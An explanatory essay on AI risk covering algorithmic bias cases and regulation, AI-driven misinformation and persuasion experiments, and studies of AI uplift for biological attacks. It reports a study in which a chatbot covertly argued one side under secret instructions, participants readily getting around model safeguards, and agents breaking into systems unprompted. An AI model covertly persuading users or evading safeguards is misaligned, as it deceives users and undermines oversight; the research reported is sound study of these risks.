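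Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a score meant much the same for both groups. ProPublica's own data support this: of the people with medium or high scores, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants faced new charges. Both sides' figures were correct. Among all defendants, about 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants faced new charges, so a tool with similar precision for both groups was bound to have at least one unequal error rate. This does not show that COMPAS was fair, because new charges reflect where police patrol as well as what people do, and the difference in charge rates does not justify Black defendants bearing more of the false alarms.

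In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Within a year or so, all three companies had released better versions. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person, although people often cite the study as evidence about face recognition.

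In December 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. Many of them produced false positives, in which the software matches two different people, 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. But the gaps varied widely, and some of the most accurate algorithms had very small ones. Several algorithms from Asian developers had no gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data was part of the cause. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a shop's security video.

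Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found a subtler fault in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They compared the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. At the score that put patients automatically into the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm scored patients by their predicted medical costs. It predicted these fairly accurately, but hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Choosing patients by health instead would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This study is the most useful of the four for people building models because the researchers traced the harm to one decision, the choice of what to predict. When they worked with the manufacturer to change that target, the bias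 fell by 84%.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many had made small paperwork mistakes or none, and had to repay years of childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to pick which claims to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

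In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

Parents came under suspicion because of the model, but they were ruined because officials read the law as requiring them to repay everything over a minor error. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. An audit of the model's error rates could have exposed the discrimination, but it would not have stopped the demands for money.

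### Rules for hiring, credit and policing

Each of these cases concerned a decision about a person, and lawmakers responded by regulating specific uses. In 2019, San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition. Canada began requiring federal departments to complete an impact assessment, which describes whom a system might harm and how, before they automate decisions. The EU later classified hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses in its AI Act.

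Bias in hiring attracted attention early. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool after finding that it excluded women. The company had trained the tool on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an annual bias audit of tools that score candidates for jobs or promotions. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

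The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio can comply by publishing it. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool rejected the right people.

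Compliance with New York City's AI hiring law looks poor. Researchers who checked 391 employers in 2024 found that only 18 had published audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply. But DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state's auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The auditors found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, while the city had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law remains in force, and the city promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Its council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

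Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was more ambitious. It covered many kinds of decisions and would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). As of early December 2026, neither version is in force.

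Colorado's new law still covers jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and education. But it drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, and relies on notice, record-keeping and human review. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes this as a more targeted approach. The change leaves much of the work of detecting discrimination to applicants. They will learn that software helped to reject them, but they can't see how it scored thousands of other people, and disparate impact can only be detected by comparing those results.

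### Bias in language models

Experiments in 2025 found that general-purpose language models also discriminate. Jiafu An and colleagues had several models score about 361,000 CVs with randomised names and qualifications. The models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. The differences were large enough to change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

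Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a different pattern when they made the task more realistic by adding details about the employer and telling the models to be selective. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, often failed, but editing the models' internal representations of race and gender brought the gaps below 2.5%. Newer models have replaced the ones in both experiments, so the exact figures are out of date. Auditors can still learn from the results that a model may pass with one set of instructions and fail with another.

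Human reviewers who see an AI's recommendation before deciding may not correct its bias either. In an experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. They picked white and non-white candidates equally often when the AI's recommendations favored neither group, but when the recommendations strongly favored one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time.

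### Fair lending after AI became "super intelligence"

Some official bodies have moved away from work on bias. The UK's AI institute dropped it from its remit in 2025, and the White House told NIST to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. Banking is a good place to see the practical effect, because US law has banned credit discrimination since 1974 and examiners visit banks to check compliance.

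The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Greenfield (2022), an OCC official, told Congress that the agency supervised banks so that AI would not "impede fair access to financial services". On 4 November 2026 the agency issued a new framework for its examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). Its title uses the name that a September order gave AI.

The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence lists credit decisions first among the uses. Its sixteen components include privacy, cybersecurity and vendor risk, but none is dedicated to fair lending. The OCC tells examiners not to treat super intelligence as a separate category of risk because it adds to existing risks such as credit and compliance, so fair lending would come under compliance. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*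 (2026), the compliance component leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged, but the OCC warns in it that opaque systems can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach. The framework sets no requirements for banks.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that this lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The group also finds the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). That objection is fair, because banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet a later component suggests that boards may set one. The group also complains that the framework overlooks boards' responsibility, but this objection is weaker because the same component gives directors and senior managers an optional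 role.

In July 2025, following a presidential order, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. Under the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025), they may not ask to see a bank's own analysis of it. They still look for disparate treatment. The OCC carried out 63 fair lending examinations in 2020, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. It later postponed all such examinations until the end of January 2026, according to press reports cited in Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*.

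The federal consumer bureau went further and ended disparate-impact liability under its credit discrimination rules from 21 July 2026. It received some 64,500 comments, and most commenters opposed the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Civil rights and housing groups have sued in Washington and Massachusetts. For now, plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws. New Jersey adopted its own rule, which mortgage lenders are challenging in court, according to Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026).

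Banks still have a legal duty to lend fairly, but OCC examiners no longer check for the kind of discrimination a model is most likely to produce. Some banks may keep testing for it anyway. Practitioners in Bank Director's *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* warn that stopping could damage a bank's reputation, and that examiners under a later president may review what it did.

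### Does bias fit "likelihood times severity"?

Multiplying likelihood by severity works fairly well for bias, because the harm is frequent enough for an assessor to measure how often it happens instead of guessing. If employers use a biased model on a million applications from Black men, and it lowers each application's chance of an interview by two percentage points, the applicants lose about 20,000 interviews. No single applicant could notice a difference that small, and the harm would not show up in a risk register that scored only the worst single event.

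As in the earlier hiring example, the total doesn't show who bears the harm. An assessor can also report separate figures for each group, but then has to choose between equal precision and equal false-positive rates across groups, and can't make that choice by calculation.

A bank can set a tolerance for bad loans but not for refusing loans on grounds of race, because disparate treatment is unlawful the first time it happens, however small the loss. Disparate impact is much closer to ordinary risk management, since a court weighs the size of the gap between groups, the business reason for the rule and the alternatives. US regulators have stopped examining for disparate impact, even though it fits their own risk-based methods better than disparate treatment does.

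## False information and manipulation

Lawmakers who wrote rules on biased AI could build on existing laws against discrimination. Officials who worried about AI and false information had less law to build on, because most false statements are legal and the US Constitution protects many of them. These officials also tended to group several different problems under one heading.

### False output, misinformation, disinformation and manipulation

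Suppose a voter asks a chatbot when her polling station closes, and it answers nine o'clock when the correct time is eight. This is a false output, and nobody meant to mislead her. If she believes it and tells her neighbours, she spreads misinformation, which is false information shared in good faith. A campaigner who knows the correct time but sends the same false answer to districts that favour the other party is spreading disinformation.

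The sentence is the same in each case and only its history differs, so nobody can tell the cases apart by reading it. The remedies also differ. Developers can make the model more accurate, and the neighbours will probably welcome a correction, but a correction would not tell the campaigner anything new, because the campaigner already knows the truth.

Manipulation means influencing people by bypassing their judgement, for example by exploiting a fear or hiding the attempt to persuade them. It doesn't require false information. A company that secretly instructs its chatbot to include political arguments in advice on household budgets is manipulating its users, even if every argument is sound.

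A label can determine whether any of the four terms applies to satire. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, an American who makes political videos, posted a fake campaign advert in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. He labelled it a parody, so none of the terms fits what he did. Elon Musk then shared the video without the label, and some people who saw his post may have thought the voice was hers.

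A true message aimed at one person is harder to classify. A campaign might learn from shopping data that a woman is caring for her sick father, and tell her, truthfully, that its opponent voted to cut home care. She may want to know that before voting. It looks more like manipulation if the campaign hides who sent the message or times it for a night when she is exhausted. But canvassers have long chosen their arguments to suit the person at the door, so a rule against all personal targeting would forbid a lot of ordinary politics.

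### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. The company withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and released a much smaller one.

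GPT-2 was weak by later standards. OpenAI's staff needed a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. But the company treated false text as a danger to assess before publication, almost four years before ChatGPT.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, the gaps between releases gave people time to study the risks and benefits. OpenAI released the full model in November, having found little reason to wait longer. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next smaller version. Other researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse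 so far".

OpenAI also released a detector that recognised about 95% of GPT-2's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. If a model wrote 1,000 of 100,000 news articles, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would flag 950 machine-written articles and 4,950 human-written ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

EFF, an American digital-rights group, had criticised OpenAI's first announcement of GPT-2 for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. Events over the next nine months gave that criticism some support. However, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and GPT-2's record is weak evidence about the far more capable models that came later.

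### The elections of 2023 and 2024

By 2023 cloning a voice was cheap and easy. Two days before Slovakia's election that September, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second. In January 2024 thousands of people in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Countries with about half the world's population were due to hold elections that year, and many officials expected large numbers of fakes.

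Researchers found far fewer than that. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during Britain's 2024 general election and 11 during that summer's European and French elections. It found no evidence that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that *WIRED* had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Campaigns were cautious too, and American researchers found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in 2024 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

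These counts miss fakes that circulated in private messages or that nobody recognised. They are also better evidence of how common the fakes were than of how they affected voters. For example, nobody can observe how Slovaks would have voted without the recording.

### What the World Economic Forum's survey measures

The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meeting, publishes a much-quoted ranking of global risks every January. "Misinformation and disinformation" came first over a two-year horizon in 2024 and, according to the research institute IISD, again in 2025. The forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks it fourth over ten years and second over two, behind "geoeconomic confrontation", which includes sanctions and trade restrictions.

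The World Economic Forum based these rankings on a survey of about 1,100 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They scored the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores. In a separate question, respondents picked the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. About 7% chose misinformation and disinformation, making it the fifth most common choice.

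The survey measures what influential people fear, not how much false information is circulating or what effect it has. The two-year and ten-year rankings leave out likelihood, which is half of what "risk" usually means. The Forum's definition also assumes much of the harm, because it requires the false information to spread widely and shift opinion towards distrust of facts and authority.

The ranking also does not isolate the effect of AI. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" is a separate entry, ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The Forum suggests respondents may see AI's harms as distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation.

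### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments give better evidence of AI's own effect because researchers can randomly assign people to talk with a persuasive chatbot or do something else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less than many people had feared, which weakens the case against targeted messages. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%.

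These methods worked by getting the models to use more information. But the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A campaign that chose the most persuasive model could therefore spread falsehoods without asking for any.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had chatbots ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first study, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points, compared with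 a chat on a neutral topic. In the second, the increase was 19.7 points.

The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. In the second study, which compared eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise its sympathisers than to convert its opponents, and an opinion survey would not detect that gain.

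All these participants were paid to take a survey, and few people seek out such conversations on their own. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to its maker, Anthropic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) therefore tested persuasion in everyday use.

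The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

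| Change towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations, a measure of how much views vary | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| On a proposed payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from chance, partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had seen the chatbot mention it. To create more opportunities for it to come up, the researchers gave everyone's version of the chatbot an economics story and suggested topics, but 40% of the targeted users never saw a mention.

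Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the targeted group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the hidden arguments reached. This is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open chat.

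The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. Among users whose chats had offered an opening for the hidden arguments in the day before the final survey, those arguments had an effect of about 0.1, although these users may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A company could try harder than the researchers did by training its model to persuade or having it draw on slanted sources, but it would run a greater risk of discovery. Even with the researchers' restrained version, targeted users were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

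### AI ads in the 2026 US midterms

American political campaigns became less cautious about using AI in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project counted at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By 11 October the researchers had found 220 videos and $137 million of spending, Rogelberg reports, and more than 70% of the videos did not disclose their use of AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the final total, which was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

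Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that federal law doesn't regulate AI in political advertising. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing labels on such ads to a patchwork of state laws.

The $187 million that campaigns paid to promote the ads was less than 3% of all spending on political ads, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Some of the ads used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a picture of a handshake. An unlabelled handshake misleads hardly anyone, so the 70% figure does not measure deception. Other ads were much closer to what people had feared. In Texas, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which a fake James Talarico, his Democratic opponent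 for the Senate, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech that the real Talarico never gave.

### From exposure to votes

Ad spending doesn't measure how many people watched an ad or believed it. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring votes by having chatbots argue for real candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is more than political ads usually achieve, but the study measured what people told researchers, and a four-point shift would have changed few of their votes.

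The effect of AI persuasion on a vote depends heavily on how many people are exposed to it. As a rough calculation, suppose a chatbot has a million users who can vote on a ballot proposal. If all of them had an open conversation as effective as the one on basic income, the proposal would gain 210,000 supporters. If one in a hundred did, it would gain 2,100, and some of those people would change their minds again or not vote. Still, 2,100 votes can decide a close contest, and Velez and colleagues don't conclude that AI persuasion is harmless.

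Fakes may also do damage that doesn't show up in votes and that none of these experiments tested for. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that some voters may stop believing anything, and that candidates may spend time correcting fakes instead of explaining their policies.

### The free-speech objection

False information and manipulation is the most contested category of AI risk, partly because the measured effects are uncertain, but mostly because of what governments might do about it. Some false speech is legally protected in the United States, whereas almost nobody defends a right to carry out cyberattacks. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not punish a man merely for lying about having won a military medal.

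Critics argue that a government can't fight misinformation without deciding what is true, and that it will sometimes be wrong or favour its own side. They can point to Facebook, which in February 2021 began removing posts claiming that the Covid-19 virus was man-made. Facebook stopped in May, while American intelligence agencies were still investigating whether the virus had come from a laboratory. A rule against AI political ads in 2026 would have fallen mostly on Republicans, which adds to the suspicion of bias.

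Defenders of provenance and labelling rules reply that governments can require information about where content came from without judging whether it is true. In a provenance system, a camera or AI tool attaches a signed record to each file, stating what made it and when. Editing programs can add their own entries, and anyone can check whether the file has been altered without a record of the change. A labelling rule is simpler because it only requires the maker to disclose the use of AI, whatever the message.

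Requiring labels answers the objection that officials would have to rule on what is true, but a label can also burden speech. In September 2024 California passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes. Satirists could publish such videos only with a label at least as large as the largest text in the video. Christopher Kohls, a satirist, sued, and the judge observed that the label would fill the entire screen of his video. The judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in 2025.

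Labels also miss a lot, because a screenshot removes the signed record and a lie typed by hand needs no AI label. A label would not reveal that a chatbot had secret political instructions, either. To detect such instructions, Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. Auditors could do this without settling who is right about basic income, although they would still have to decide what counts as a slanted answer.

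In January 2025 President Trump accused the previous administration of using the fight against misinformation as a cover for censorship, and the White House later told NIST to remove the word "misinformation" from its AI risk framework. Britain's AI institute said it would not work on freedom of speech, but its researchers took part in both large Hackenburg studies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the narrower term "harmful manipulation".

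The narrower idea of manipulation fits risk management better, because developers can test how persuasive a model is before they release it. It also lets a regulator act against hidden persuasion without taking a side in the policy dispute. But the regulator has to decide what separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and the idea doesn't cover accidental errors, such as when a voter arrives too late to vote because a chatbot gave her the wrong closing time for the polls.

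## Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Nearly every country already forbids cyberattacks and biological weapons, so governments can act against them without facing the free-speech problem. The difficulty is that the knowledge behind these attacks has both good and bad uses. A programmer who finds a flaw in a hospital's software can repair it or use it to break in, and a virologist who studies how a virus spreads may be working on a vaccine or a weapon. Officials call such knowledge "dual-use", and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied the term to the most powerful AI models.

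Cyberattacks and biological weapons are both forms of misuse, unlike cases where AI agents have broken into systems without being told to. The size of the risk therefore depends on how many people want to attack, what they could already do without AI, and how much more they can do with it, which is called uplift. A model can answer detailed questions about viruses and still give an attacker little uplift if the attacker could find the same facts with a search engine.

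### How an uplift study works

Researchers measure uplift in much the same way as doctors test a drug.

1. Choose the people and the task. Researchers decide which attackers worry them, such as people with no laboratory training, and recruit volunteers with similar skills. They set a harmless task that calls for the same abilities.
2. Divide the volunteers at random. One group may use AI as well as the internet. The control group has only ordinary tools, usually the internet without AI.
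3. Give both groups the same time and equipment, and block the control group's access to AI.
4. Score the results. Judges follow criteria that the researchers wrote in advance, and don't know who had AI.
5. Compare the groups. If 10 of 100 people succeed without AI and 20 of 100 succeed with it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or twofold. Researchers also calculate the range of effects that would fit the data, because in a small study a few lucky volunteers can create a difference or hide one.

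"Twofold" can mislead, since it would also describe a rise from one success in 1,000 to two. Neither way of expressing uplift is enough to estimate risk, which also depends on how many people would try, and no uplift study measures that.

The choice of control group can change how much danger a model seems to add. Before the AI company Reflection released its model Beam in 2026, it ran a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company compared Beam with Kimi K3, a rival's model, to estimate how much danger the release would add. The trial involved no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant, so Reflection treated it as one piece of evidence among several. Comparing against a rival makes sense for a company deciding on one release. But if every developer compares its model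 with the latest rival, each new model can seem to add little danger even as the total increase over an ordinary search engine becomes large.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for models, are much cheaper than trials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the best model did better than 94% of expert virologists at practical troubleshooting on one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test. That score is evidence of a hazard, but it doesn't measure uplift. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. A benchmark also has no control group, so it can't show how far the novice would have got without AI. Benchmarks can also understate uplift, because someone who questions several models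 for weeks may learn more than a single answer would reveal.

### Early biological studies and the 2025 safeguards

In June 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a class exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named several viruses that might cause one. The exercise alarmed many policymakers, but it had no control group.

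Two larger studies in January 2024 compared people who had a language model with people who did not. At the American research institute RAND, small teams played attackers for several weeks and planned a biological attack. Some had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts then judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Both increases were small enough to be due to chance.

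*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the early controlled studies found limited evidence of substantial uplift from AI beyond what the internet provides. Those studies are now outdated because they used models far weaker than today's. They also tested only planning and information, and had so few participants that they could have missed a moderate effect.

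In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company added filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and tightened its security against theft of the model. Its staff had run a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Zhang and colleagues report that such trials contributed to the decision to use stricter safeguards, but typically had only 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold in its safety framework.

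OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on its biological safeguards as a precaution.

The models had improved since 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI also now wanted proof that a model gave no uplift, whereas the early studies had looked for proof that it did. A trial with ten people can seldom provide that, so a company that follows this rule will add safeguards unless its model is clearly weak. This is a mild form of the precautionary approach, because the companies still released the models. A filter that blocks a terrorist's question will sometimes block a vaccine researcher's too. Adding safeguards was still reasonable, even on such limited evidence, because the possible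 loss is so large and most users never ask about dangerous viruses.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

The best test of how much AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, with no instructions beyond safety training. Their tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The rest had the internet, including YouTube.

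| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who came to nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, AI made no detectable difference. People with AI had an advantage in growing cells that just missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among regular attenders. They also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Across the tasks, more people with AI than without it reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance.

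With nine successes in total, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% don't prove that AI is useless to novices. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and specialists and experienced forecasters had also expected far more people to finish. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. The top of the pooled range is 2.62, so mid-2025 models probably could not turn most novices into competent virologists.

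The volunteers' opinions were consistent with AI having a modest effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people who had AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result for work on a computer. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of questions and design problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had experts' scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI scored higher than experts without it on three of them. Nearly 90%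 of participants reported little difficulty in getting around the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information.

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some questions and answers were also available online. But the estimated uplift is too large to dismiss because of these limitations, and the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

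### Hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the gap between the two trials is that AI can supply knowledge but not skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) checked that explanation against the laboratory participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, carried out the analysis with RAND.

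A reanalysis examined a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that poor manual skill was the problem. However, many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded was 41%, not 21%.

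Choosing the pieces needed no manual skill. The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 41% is an upper estimate, as the researchers acknowledge, and people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial. Developers have released many better models since August 2025, and if bad advice held people back, these models may remove that obstacle.

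Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of comparable size with the models of late 2026. Trials take months to run and longer to analyse, so newer models have replaced the ones tested by the time results appear. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

The studies also differ in whom they count as a novice, what the control group may use and how they score success, so their figures are hard to compare. On 24 November 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on such studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft. "SI" is short for super intelligence, the official US name for AI. NIST had already issued a draft on benchmarks, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until the end of March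 2026. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the earlier draft warned that automated benchmarks work less well for evaluations that involve people. Uplift studies involve people, so they needed their own guidance. The new draft is separate from NIST's guidance on how developers should manage misuse.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

Sceptics of biological uplift argue that information was never the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and a place to work unnoticed. The sceptics' best historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. It had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members, but its several attempts to spread biological agents failed. Sceptics conclude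 that a lone amateur with a chatbot will fail too.

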